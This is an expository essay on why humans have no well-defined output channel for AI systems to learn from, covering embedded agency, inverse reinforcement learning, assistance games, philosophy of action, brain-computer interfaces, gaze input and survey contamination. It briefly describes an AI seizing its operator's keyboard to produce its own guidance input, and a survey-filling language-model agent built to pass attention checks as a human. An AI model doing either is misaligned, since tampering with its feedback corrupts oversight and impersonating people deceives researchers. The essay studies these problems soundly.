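# Why humans have no well-defined output channel

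## What an output channel is, and the claim that humans have none

An output channel would be a part of the physical world whose state equals exactly an agent's actions. The idea comes from the mathematics of decision-making, where an agent is anything that chooses and its environment is everything else. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations from it. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, often borrows this picture. Many of its plans have a machine learn a person's wishes from their behaviour, which the machine must find somewhere, such as at a keyboard or a microphone or in front of a camera. In December 2019, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* that humans have no well-defined output channels, so there is no such place to look.

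The claim that humans have no well-defined output channel is neither trivial nor plainly false, but seeing why takes a little theory. It can sound trivial because everybody knows that keyboards pick up stray presses, and it can sound false because people type and computers read what they type.

### A player outside the game, an agent inside the world

A man playing a video game has a very clear output channel. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls him Alexei. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. A log of the controller is a complete record of what he did in the game. Anything else he does while playing, such as swearing at the screen, has no effect on the game and isn't part of his output. Because nothing in the game can alter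 him, he doesn't need to think about himself.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, is a mathematically exact version of Alexei. At each step it sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. Its environment is unknown, so it considers every program q that might be generating the observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. A program q fits the history so far if U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, which means that a universal computer U, running q on the actions, outputs the observations and rewards. The output channel appears in this equation as the actions, which are an input that q cannot write. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because its policy, the rule by which it picks actions,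 stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. The name refers to Descartes, who thought mind and body were different substances. A Cartesian boundary is the assumed clean border between an agent and its environment, which only actions and observations cross.

Emmy, the other character in *Embedded Agency*, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into, and her choice of action is itself a fact about her environment. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded and give it four properties: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as its environment. They warn that these properties are entangled. For example, a world much larger than Emmy might contain a copy of her with the same code and the same experiences.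 Whether her decision then controls one robot or two depends on where one draws the line around "Emmy", and physics does not determine where that line goes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI cannot represent this case, because a world containing a second AIXI is outside the class of environments that AIXI considers.

Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct way to remove the boundary and keep the rest of the theory. Their variant, joint AIXI, treats its own actions as more data to predict, on a similar footing to its percepts. They proved that certain sequences of actions make its predictions fail even in a very simple environment, which returns each action as the next percept. This is a worst-case result, because an adversary chooses the actions and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. A normalized version of the same predictor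 does learn deterministic environments. Still, the result suggests that the boundary is more than a notational convenience.

### Methods that take the human's action as given

Wentworth extended this problem from the machine's inputs and outputs to those of people. People live inside the world, as Emmy does, but several well-known methods for teaching machines what people want treat the person as Alexei.

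Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants, in the form of a reward function, from the agent's observed actions. (Ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way, from a reward to the behaviour that earns most of it.) Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The data are pairs (s, a), a state of the world and the action the agent took in it, and a full record of one episode has the form (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ). For each candidate reward function R, the learner asks how probable these actions would be if they came from somebody pursuing R, and it weighs the candidates by Bayes' rule:

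P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R).

People make mistakes, so the usual model makes good actions more likely than bad ones, but not certain. This randomness describes how the person chooses. The formula has no term for the possibility that someone else was responsible for aᵢ.

In a post on the method's pitfalls, Steinhardt and Evans say it assumes that observations are already structured as state-action pairs. They consider this reasonable for an expert parking a car, where a recorder can log the signals to the steering wheel and the brake, but they say it fails for YouTube videos or history books. A film of two pilots in a cockpit is not divided into states and actions, and a pilot may act by nudging the controls or nodding to his colleague, so an algorithm must detect that an action occurred before it can infer its purpose. They find logs of computer use more promising,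 because a website can store both what the user saw and each click and scroll. In that setting, a keyboard seems the obvious choice of output channel.

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act together, and the machine must serve goals that only the person knows, inferring them from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined this game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and called it CIRL, after the title. The person and the machine receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person sees. Under the definition, the two players "observe each other's action selection" at every step.

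A lot depends on that clause, as the paper's own example shows. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person can make two items in all, and the robot can make ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot begins with every value of θ equally likely and expects the person to make what she likes better. It observes two paperclips, concludes that θ is above a half (three quarters, on average), and makes ninety paperclips. But suppose θ is actually 0.1, and the two paperclips came from a jammed machine, not from her. The robot has made goods worth 9 to her when ninety staples would have been worth 81. The robot reasoned correctly, but the game defines only a set of human actions and has the robot observe one of them. It doesn't include how the observation comes about.

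The clause has not changed in ten years of progress. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot revises its belief about the goal after each observed human action. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that repeats over many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action but not the preference, and both then receive their common reward. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over enough rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. This is a strong result about the action in the model, but it cannot establish whether a given keypress is that action.

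The most impressive experiment avoids the difficulty by taking place inside a video game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in an environment based on Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant guesses the intended house from the human's past actions. A simulated builder working alone finished about 71 per cent of the goal with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the same builder finished about 80 per cent with 158. The assistant also reduced the number of actions that real players needed. The human can only do nothing, move one step, place a block or break one, and the game engine records each action unambiguously, so the human is in the same position as Alexei. The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can work when the human has a well-defined output channel, but it doesn't show that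 humans have one outside Minecraft.

Today's instruction-following chatbots and agents infer what the user wants done from text, and they treat that text as the user's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) connects these systems with the older methods. The paper describes the prompt as a starting state drawn from the distribution of user queries. It describes training on human feedback, in which people mark the better of two responses, as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, with the recorded preferences as evidence of what people want.

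Text labeled as a user's may not have been written by a person. In the first version of its Model Spec, the company's rulebook for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) used the role "user" for whatever end users typed, and also as "a catch-all" for other data it wished to pass to the model. The application set the role, and the label recorded how a text arrived. OpenAI has since revised the document.

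### The keyboard, the cat and the patch

Wentworth imagines an AI that communicates with its human operator through a screen and keyboard, and tries to work out what the operator wants from the keyboard input. He lists three ways this could go wrong. First, the AI might take control of the keyboard, on purpose or by accident, and produce the input it was supposed to learn from. He calls this wireheading, a term for when a system tampers with its own source of reward or guidance. Second, a cat might occasionally walk across the keyboard, and the AI might not realize that this input isn't from the human. Third, the programmers might patch the code to filter out the cat's input, and the patch might also discard confusing but important input from the human.

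He argues that nobody can declare all information from a keyboard to be direct output from the human. Better devices exist, such as voice recognition, but he expects similar problems with them eventually. He writes that nothing in the world is "the entire output channel, and nothing but the output channel".

That phrase combines three requirements, and a device can meet one while failing another. *Purity* means that the channel carries only the human's actions. The cat violates it. *Completeness* means that the channel carries all of the human's actions. The patch was meant to restore purity, but it violates completeness. *Robustness* means that the channel stays pure and complete even when the AI can affect it. An AI destroys purity if it types on the operator's keyboard, and completeness if it blocks her keys. A keyboard in a locked room without a cat might look sound for years only because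 the AI had left it alone, in which case it would still lack robustness.

Making an output channel either pure or complete is easy, but making it both is hard. An unplugged keyboard is perfectly pure because it records nothing, including anything the operator did not do. A recording of every physical event in the room would include everything she did there, but her actions would be hard to pick out from all the other movements, such as those of a cat or the air.

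A method that infers wishes from behaviour can still work when some of the behaviour is missing, but it has trouble when the gaps follow a pattern. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student whose online records show her reading course notes and Wikipedia most days, but show much less of the exam she was studying for and the internship it led to. From these records, she might seem to read course notes for fun. So the methods could work with something weaker than Wentworth's "entire", namely a record whose gaps do not mislead, but confirming this requires knowing a fair amount about what is missing.

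The passage supports a universal claim with only one device, three mishaps and a prediction about better devices. The argument relies on the idea of an embedded agent. The operator, the cat and the AI all belong to the same physical world as the keyboard, so any of them can press the same key. Wentworth presents the keyboard as one of nine examples, which also include drunkenness and the drift of people's values with age, and he warns that patching the problems one by one would miss their common cause. He also holds that the point applies beyond machines that learn values. A system that keeps a person in the loop and simply asks for her judgement must still locate her, and a cat on the keyboard can still mislead it.

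Some readers of the post disagreed with the diagnosis. One commenter thought Wentworth had misidentified the problem, since anyone can create a channel but can't secure it against hacking, so its signals can't be assumed to come from a particular source. In the terms above, the commenter accepted that a channel can be pure and complete in ordinary conditions and denied only that it can be robust. The cat example counts against this reading because it involves no hacker. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected machines with common sense to cope with most of these problems. Wentworth himself argued that an AI won't solve the problem just by being uncertain about where exactly the channel is, because no such channel exists.

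Another commenter proposed restating each of the nine examples as a question of the form "what is X?". The keyboard example became the question of what it means for a person to "say" something. Wentworth disliked the suggestion that this was a matter of drawing boundaries around words. He wanted a mathematical framework for such intuitions, like the one information theory gave for information, but did not claim to have one. The commenter's question still needs an answer, and it is similar to one philosophers of action ask about the difference between what a person does and what merely happens in her body.

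## Which link between brain and text is the human's action

Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that his arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* says this is commonly read as a question about why some risings of an arm are actions and others are not. If somebody tickles a sleeper and her arm goes up, she hasn't raised it, and the puzzle is what raising an arm has that this event lacks. For a machine that learns from a keyboard, the same puzzle applies to a finger going down on a key. It remains even if no animal, AI or other person touches the operator's keyboard.

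An action is something a person does, rather than something that happens in or to her body. Behaviour is whatever an observer could see her body do. Output is broader and includes anything she does or conveys, intentionally or not. A sneeze is behaviour but not an action. Adding up a bill in her head is an action, though an observer can't see it. A blush is an output because other people can learn something from it, but it isn't an action. Wentworth's channel must carry only a person's actions, so it should leave out the sneeze and include the mental arithmetic.

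### One typed word, followed inward

Suppose an operator types "wait" to an AI agent that is about to send an email. Activity in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives voluntary movement, sends signals down the nerves of her arm. Her fingers press the keys, autocorrect may change what she typed, and the resulting text reaches the agent. The agent receives only this text, so the text is the natural first candidate for her action.

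The text an agent receives can differ from what a person typed. If she types the surname Wair, autocorrect can turn it into "Wait", and the agent halts. The text also omits a "wait" that she typed but deleted before sending because she changed her mind.

A log of raw keystrokes would handle both cases, but if her wrist rests on the space bar while she reaches for her coffee, the log fills with spaces she didn't type in any meaningful sense. And if the switch under a key has failed, the log will miss that key even when she presses it firmly.

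A camera filming her hands would record her pressing the dead key, but it would also record her fingers twitching as she dozes off. When she holds a key down for three seconds, she is doing something, but her finger isn't moving, so a record of movements would have a gap there.

Electrodes on the nerves of her forearm would register the effort of holding, but they would register just as clearly the jerk of her hand away from a hot mug, a reflex that runs through the spinal cord and needs no decision. If an anaesthetic has blocked the nerve, it will carry no signal below the block, however hard she tries to press the key. Some philosophers think that trying is the most basic action, because a person whose fingers are suddenly paralysed can still try to move them.

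The remaining candidate is the motor cortex. Some of the activity that goes with typing "wait" may appear there when she only imagines typing it. She can also go over the email in her mind, decide that it is fine and type nothing, in which case she has approved it without preparing any movement.

Each link closer to the brain avoids the failures of the next link out but has failures of its own. Some of these failures are more common than others. Dead keys are rare, and a designer who just reads keystrokes will nearly always be right about what the operator typed. Still, none of the five links is her action.

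Speech has the same problem. Software may transcribe a cough as "huh" and drop a word that a speaker whispered. A person makes sounds when she talks in her sleep, but none when she mouths "not now" across a room. A yawn moves the jaw without forming a word, while somebody with a paralysed mouth may be struggling to speak. Hiccups start with a nerve signal that nobody chose, and in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, an attempt to speak may send no usable signal to the mouth. Measurements of the motor cortex make it possible to test whether the innermost link is the best one.

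### What a definition of action can settle

Donald Davidson's account of action, which he began to publish in 1963, seems to pick out one link. It defines an action as a bodily movement with the right kind of cause, namely a reason, which consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, which would make just as much sense of the trip. Davidson argued that the haircut is Larry's actual reason because it caused him to go. This already makes it hard for a machine to learn what Larry wants, since the trip looks the same in either case.

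For Davidson, everything after the movement is a consequence that gives the same action another description. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. He has performed one action, which is intentional when described as turning on the light and unintentional when described as alerting the burglar. Davidson wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." The operator who typed Wair likewise performed one action, which was intentional when described as typing a name and unintentional when described as halting the agent.

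So Davidson's answer is the finger movement, but only when it has the right cause. A twitch and a keypress could follow exactly the same path, and a perfect recording of that path would be identical in both cases, even though only the keypress is an action. The movement alone is therefore not enough to identify the action, and a device would have to record the cause as well.

Even that would not be enough, as Davidson himself showed. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His desire and belief caused the very movement that would satisfy the desire, yet he did not choose to let go. Philosophers call this causal deviance. The same thing could happen at a keyboard. An employee longs to send her resignation letter, and the thought makes her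 hand shake so badly that it hits Enter. An instrument that recorded her wish, her belief, the keypress and the causal path between them would capture everything the simple definition requires, and would still count an accident as a decision.

One influential repair requires that an action be sensitive to changed conditions. The climber's shaking hand would not have adjusted its release if the rope had been stickier, and he would still have trembled if he had learned that a latch fastened the rope to his hips. A man who let go on purpose would have adapted to both. In a related proposal, Harry Frankfurt held that what matters is whether the person guides the movement while it is happening, which we miss if we look only at what came before.

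Sensitivity is the most useful idea here for a machine because it sometimes leaves traces. When a typist notices a wrong letter and fixes it, the log contains evidence that she was guiding her typing. But the condition is mostly about what she would have done in circumstances that did not arise, which a log can't record. Formal tests of agency apply the same idea by varying the circumstances. The repair has not settled the debate either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have no agreed solution to causal deviance, and some argue that the rivals of causal theories have similar problems.

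The best-known rival comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who tied intentional action to the agent's own knowledge of what she is doing. On her view, if someone asks a man why he is pumping water and he sincerely replies that he wasn't aware he was, then he was not doing it intentionally. This suggests a practical test, which is to ask the person. Software applies this test whenever it displays a box with the question "Are you sure?" Davidson challenged the definition with the example of a man who writes heavily to make ten carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is doing so intentionally. The test is also harder for a machine to use, because the answer arrives as another click, and people click through such boxes out of habit.

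Disputed cases like the nervous climber are rare in keyboard data, so engineers can design keyboards without philosophers having to agree on what counts as an action. Such cases are much more common in data from video, electrodes in the brain or the eyes.

### Reflexes, classifiers and forgotten passwords

In the essay on inverse reinforcement learning that the two pilots come from, Steinhardt and Evans also imagine that somebody attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. They suggest that philosophers and neuroscientists might consider the mental processes that came before the blow to decide whether it is an action that reveals something about his values. A learning algorithm that has only the video cannot examine those processes.

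What it would probably do is use an off-the-shelf action classifier, a program that assigns labels to stretches of video. The labels then take the place of the actions in the formula for inferring rewards. Some invented numbers show how much can hang on this. Suppose the algorithm starts with a probability of 0.1 that the pilot enjoys fighting. Suppose too that a pilot who enjoys it would choose to strike with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't with probability 0.1. If the blow enters the formula as a choice, the probability that he enjoys fighting becomes

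(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

If the blow was a reflex that either man would have shown with probability 0.9, the figure stays at 0.1. The two calculations use the same video and differ only in whether the blow counts as an action. Whoever built the classifier decided that, perhaps without thinking about reflexes.

This is why Steinhardt and Evans warn that such a classifier locks in contentious assumptions. More data of the same kind would not correct them, because the algorithm never observes the mental processes that lead from what people want to what they do. It would be better to have the algorithm allow for both hypotheses, choice and reflex, but somebody would still have to supply the probability of a reflex.

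In their other example, an algorithm infers a person's goals from the key-presses on her laptop. She keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them, so the algorithm may conclude that her goal is to reset passwords. She makes every key-press intentionally, but the pattern is explained by her forgetting, which is not an action and does not appear in the log. They also mention someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. He may believe it works, he may want its side effects, or he may have picked up the wrong pill. The last case resembles the burglar's, since the man swallowed a pill intentionally but did not intentionally take that drug. Even a channel that recorded every action perfectly would not show which description of the action the person had in mind.

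### Whether it helps to move inward

If fingers and keys are too far from the person's intention, the action might be in the brain. The best test of this so far comes from research on brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain activity directly into text or movement and can give paralysed people a way to communicate. Most speech interfaces require the user to try to speak, which is tiring. Researchers and prospective users have also worried that a device might pick up words the user is only thinking.

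Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied this in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, *Cell*, 2025). Three could produce some sound but could not speak intelligibly. The fourth, called T17, depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes. The participants tried to say seven short words aloud, mimed them, imagined them in three different ways, heard them and read them silently. A simple classifier then guessed the word from the brain activity. Random guessing would have been right 14.3 per cent of the time.

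In three participants, signals from electrodes in one small region of the motor cortex were enough for a classifier to identify words better than chance in all seven conditions. In one woman, the classifier was more accurate for words she merely heard (92.1 per cent) than for words she tried to say (80.0 per cent). The patterns for a given word were similar across conditions, but weaker when the person was not attempting to speak. Earlier work reviewed in *Decoding Inner Speech Using Electrocorticography* had found that spoken and silent speech engage a common network of brain regions.

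Imagined speech can be decoded well enough to communicate with. Three participants imagined saying whole sentences while a decoder turned them into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got 14, 24 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. Two of the participants tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rates ranged from 26 to 54 per cent. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also did better than chance on imagined speech.

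The researchers had asked these participants to imagine words. To test whether private speech was also readable, Kunz and colleagues gave one woman, T12, a task that never mentioned speech. She memorized three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. People often do this by repeating "up, right, up" to themselves, and all three directions were readable from her speech area before she moved. When she memorized a single arrow, which hardly needs rehearsing, its direction was not readable there, although the hand movement was the same. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted.

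The arrow result was weaker and came later in the only other person who tried the task. When participants thought freely in response to a prompt, the decoder's output was mostly gibberish, and nobody extracted a full, intelligible sentence from private thought. Still, the researchers recovered pieces of speech that participants had not intended to say.

T12 also provided something close to the opposite case. When she memorized a figure made of three lines and then drew it, decoding the lines' directions from her speech area did no better than chance. She had presumably kept the shape in mind as a picture. Memorizing it was something she did, but it was not detectable in this part of the motor cortex, though it may well have been elsewhere in her brain.

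Moving inward did make it possible to distinguish trying to say a word from imagining it. When the researchers mixed attempted and imagined words at random, they found a consistent difference in overall activity between the two, which they call a "motor-intent" dimension. They also found it in T17, whose mouth stays still either way, so an observer would see no difference. For philosophers who locate action in trying, this is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the relevant event.

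The team used the difference as a safeguard. They trained a decoder on attempted sentences labelled with their sounds and on imagined sentences labelled as silence. The decoder still decoded attempted speech about as well as before and largely ignored imagined speech, although the team tested it only on recordings, not in live use.

That safeguard is useless for people who would rather communicate by imagining speech, because they imagine both their private remarks and the ones they intend to share. Kunz and colleagues gave T12 a keyword instead. The device decoded nothing until she had imagined saying it, and in live tests it was right 98.75 per cent of the time about whether she had. This is a good result from one person. But the keyword works because T12 and the researchers had agreed on what it would mean, and they did not find that agreement in her motor cortex. Similarly, the decoder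 that ignores imagined speech learned which trials were attempts from the instructions participants were following, and people do not get such instructions in ordinary life.

### When looking counts as a command

The muscles of the eye raise the same difficulty without surgery. Robert Jacob, who built some of the early systems that let people operate a computer by looking at it, describes in *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques* (1991) what happens when the computer treats gaze as a mouse. At first, users enjoy being able to act on things just by looking at them. Soon every glance sets off another command, and they can't look anywhere safely. Jacob called this the Midas Touch, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold.

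Two gaps separate eye movements from a command, and Jacob closed only the first, between the movements and where the user thinks he is looking. The eyes jump from point to point and rest on each for roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds, and during each rest they keep jittering without the person noticing. In three seconds of recording, the signal jumped about wildly, while the user thought he was looking at a few places on the screen. Averaging the signal made it smoother but wrong, because the eyes had moved in jumps. So Jacob wrote a program that waited until the eye had stayed within about half a degree for 100 milliseconds and then reported that the user was looking there. It reduced the three seconds to about six looks. Jacob wanted the output to match what the user thought he was doing, even when the eye muscles were doing something else.

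That lets the computer infer from muscle movements that a person is looking at something, but not that the look is a command. People often look at a button deliberately in order to read it, so separating actions from mere movements isn't enough. The system also has to tell looking to read from looking to give a command. Jacob judged the two cases "impossible to distinguish in general" and settled for techniques that worked in particular situations.

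Thirty-five years later, the problem is still called the Midas touch. The most common remedy, according to *Eyes on Many* (2026), is dwell, in which the user confirms a choice by looking at it for a fixed time. *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (Dastgheib and Pourmahdian, 2026) compared a half-second dwell with ordinary clicking in 69 people who had to select one target after another. The error rate was 19.1 per cent with gaze and 1.8 per cent by hand. Nearly all the gaze errors (99.2 per cent) were unintended activations, whereas nearly all the hand errors were clicks that missed. Hiding distracting parts of the display slightly reduced the number of timeouts but did not reduce unintended activations.

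The figures need a large caveat because no participant used an eye tracker. Participants moved a mouse or trackpad, and software added the lag and jitter typical of gaze. The experiment therefore shows how a dwell rule performs with simulated gaze, and is weaker evidence of how often real gaze would select something the person didn't intend. Still, half a second falls within the range Jacob gives for an ordinary look, so a rule like this would probably misfire.

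Designers have looked in both directions along the chain for clearer signs of what the user intends. In one popular arrangement, the user looks at a target and pinches her fingers to confirm it. The pinch resembles T12's keyword because people seldom make it by accident and everyone involved knows what it means. Relying on it makes the channel purer by ignoring most of what the person does. *GazeTune* (2026) proposes letting the user correct her gaze selection by touching a wearable device such as a smartwatch. *Anticipation Before Action* (2026) looks for a sign of intention in the brain's electrical activity, measured at the scalp.

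### Nods, hesitation and silence

A keyboard captures even less. The pilots in the video communicate partly by nodding, and a person at a desk also nods, frowns, sighs and leans back. When an assistant proposes a plan, the operator may type "fine" with a frown or sigh that any colleague in the room would take as a no. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes three kinds of feedback that people can give a learning machine. Explicit feedback is a button push or a simple phrase, implicit feedback comes through faces, posture and tone of voice, and intrinsic feedback comes from biological signals that arise automatically and often unconsciously.

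Their main example of intrinsic feedback is the brain's response to a mistake. When a person makes an error or sees one, the electrical activity at her scalp dips within about 80 to 300 milliseconds and then peaks between about 200 and 500. Researchers have used this response to signal to a machine that it has made a mistake. The response doesn't require the person to decide anything, so it falls outside the definition of an output channel, even though it might be among the best evidence available of what she wants.

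A system meant to learn a person's wishes need not always limit its evidence to her actions. It has no reason to discard a wince just because she didn't perform it. The usual formula calculates how probable a choice would be if she had certain goals, but for a wince the system should calculate how probable an automatic response would be. This requires knowing whether the movement was a choice or an automatic response, as with the pilot's blow.

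Hesitation is a harder case because a device may record it without anyone being able to interpret it. A timestamped log can show that the operator took forty seconds to click "approve", but not whether she had doubts or was interrupted by a phone call.

Silence leaves nothing to record. An agent writes that it will send the email at noon unless the operator objects, and by noon it has received no reply. She may have agreed, missed the message, or pressed the dead key. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner that wrongly believes a person can take some action may infer that she places a high value on not taking it. An operator who cannot object would then seem to strongly favor the plan. Davidson's definition also helps little, because sitting still involves no bodily movement that a reason could cause.

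Some models count doing nothing as an action because their designers included it as one. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and each day either works or waits. She waits until the last possible day. One model assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does the work, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. Another model allows that she may give too much weight to near-term downsides and rewards, as procrastinators do, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

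The second model is better because it is based on a better theory of Alice. But the input to both models included, each day, the fact that she was there and waiting. A keyboard log of the same period would be blank for eight days, just as it would be if she had left town.

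## Signals the human did not send, and the errors of filtering them out

A keyboard can also produce text while its operator is out of town. Her cat may walk across it, a key may jam, her son may play a game on it, or a program may type in her name. These are spurious inputs, signals on a device that are not actions of the person the machine is learning from. A filter can remove a cat's typing rather well, but because it sorts signals by how they look, it can also discard some of the things people most need to tell a machine when those look strange.

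### Cats, faults and strangers

Input from animals and accidents is usually meaningless, so it is fairly easy to spot. A cat or an elbow types something like "gggghbn". Accidental input is harder to spot when the key performs an action. If a cat steps on Enter, it sends whatever the operator had half written, and the message contains only her words.

Device faults can be harder to notice. A jammed key repeats a letter that the operator pressed once, so only the first letter came from her. Microphone input may not come from the user at all. A voice assistant may wake because somebody on television said a word that resembles its name, and speech recognition software sometimes turns silence or background noise into a fluent sentence that can't be told apart from real speech by its text alone.

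Input from other people is a different problem because it really is human. Many psychologists and pollsters recruit participants through websites that pay people to fill in questionnaires. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Leib Litman describes a worldwide trade in completing surveys for money, in which people swap advice on getting into studies and buy and sell worker accounts. He found that an apparent bot was a person in another country who spoke little English. A test for human typing would correctly pass this person, but the researcher would still be wrong about whose opinions she had collected.

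### Answers that nobody composed

Online surveys also supply the best measurements of spurious input from machines. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys by itself. He gave a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, a general prompt of about 500 words and an invented identity with an age, income, education and home state. The program recorded its answers so that later ones would agree with earlier ones. It paused as if to read, moved the mouse as a human would, and typed key by key, with typos and corrections.

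Westwood's AI survey respondent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention-check trials, which survey researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. Its answers were also consistent. When it posed as people over 65, it reported about three children each but no hours at children's sporting events, as expected of parents whose children are adults. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

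This shows that a program can pass as a survey participant, but not that many do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that the debate mixes up three cases: people who get a chatbot's help with their answers, programs that complete a survey once a person gives them the link, and programs that survive in a survey company's pool of participants without human involvement. They say Westwood demonstrated only the second. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. The distinction is still useful because the evidence for each case is so different.

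Participants in online studies often get help from chatbots. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3 per cent of participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes an experiment in which up to 24 per cent of paid workers used a language model although the instructions asked them not to. It also reports survey answers containing phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do." Most cases are less obvious. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, a later version of the paper, reports a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them were probably consulting a chatbot, but people also copy and paste their own sentences.

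A perfect record of a participant's actions would include her pasting in a chatbot's answer, but that answer isn't much evidence of what she thinks about the question. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that the chatbot may shape how she arrives at an answer as well as how she words it. If she reads its suggestion, finds it reasonable and submits it, there may be no fact about which parts of the answer were hers.

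*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey containing twelve tests for AI. The researchers gave it in person to 211 people, so they knew that these answers came from humans. Five of the tests often caught AI agents and almost never caught people. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of these five. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6.0 per cent on Prolific to 41.0 per cent on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The online figures only approximate the share of respondents that are programs, because some people may have failed by looking up answers or pasting text.

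The suspect responses also changed a result. The last question was how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents from Mechanical Turk gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among the people tested in person. Once Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test, the average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The filter probably worked as intended, but people who see nothing wrong with using AI are presumably more likely to use it, and so to fail the tests. Removing them would also lower the average, even though their ratings were sincere.

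### What a cat detector detects

PawSense, a Windows program by Chris Niswander, is a working version of the patch that Wentworth imagined. According to BitBoost's *Some Frequently Asked Questions About PawSense*, nearly all cat paws are wider than a key, so a paw often presses several keys at once, and its weight and changing angle make the timing of the presses unusual. PawSense combines these clues with the cat's overall pattern of movement as it walks or lies down. According to Priceonomics, it usually detects a cat within one or two steps, then blocks the typing and can play a sound meant to annoy the animal.

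BitBoost's *Advanced features of PawSense* lists some sensible exceptions to the rule: typing mistakes, keys held down to repeat a letter, and foreign languages, which people still type in a recognizably human way. If a game requires holding down Control, Shift, 1, Q and Tab together, the player has to set PawSense to ignore that combination.

When a baby bangs on the keyboard with open hands, BitBoost expects PawSense to treat it much like a cat. If the baby carefully pecks at one key at a time, PawSense will accept it as human. This is correct, but it would not help a machine trying to learn what the baby's mother wanted.

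PawSense detects a way of pressing keys that is common in cats and rare in adults. An operator who slaps the keyboard with her palm to stop her agent from emailing the wrong people presses the keys in much the same way. BitBoost gives no figures for how often PawSense misses a cat or blocks a person.

### The filter's two errors

A filter can accept a spurious signal or reject a real one. Even if it makes few errors overall, it can still reject a large share of the important messages. Suppose that, of 10,000 inputs to a keyboard, 9,900 are ordinary messages from the operator, 50 are unusual but important messages from her, and 50 come from the cat. The filter rejects 98 per cent of the cat's inputs, 0.1 per cent of the ordinary messages and 30 per cent of the unusual ones.

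| Input | Number | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | 9,900 | 9.9 | 9,890.1 |
| Unusual but important human | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Cat | 50 | 49 | 1 |

The filter makes 9.9 + 15 + 1 = 25.9 errors, so it is right 99.74 per cent of the time, but it discards 15 of the 50 messages that matter most. These unusual messages are half a per cent of what the operator types, but 60 per cent of her messages that it discards.

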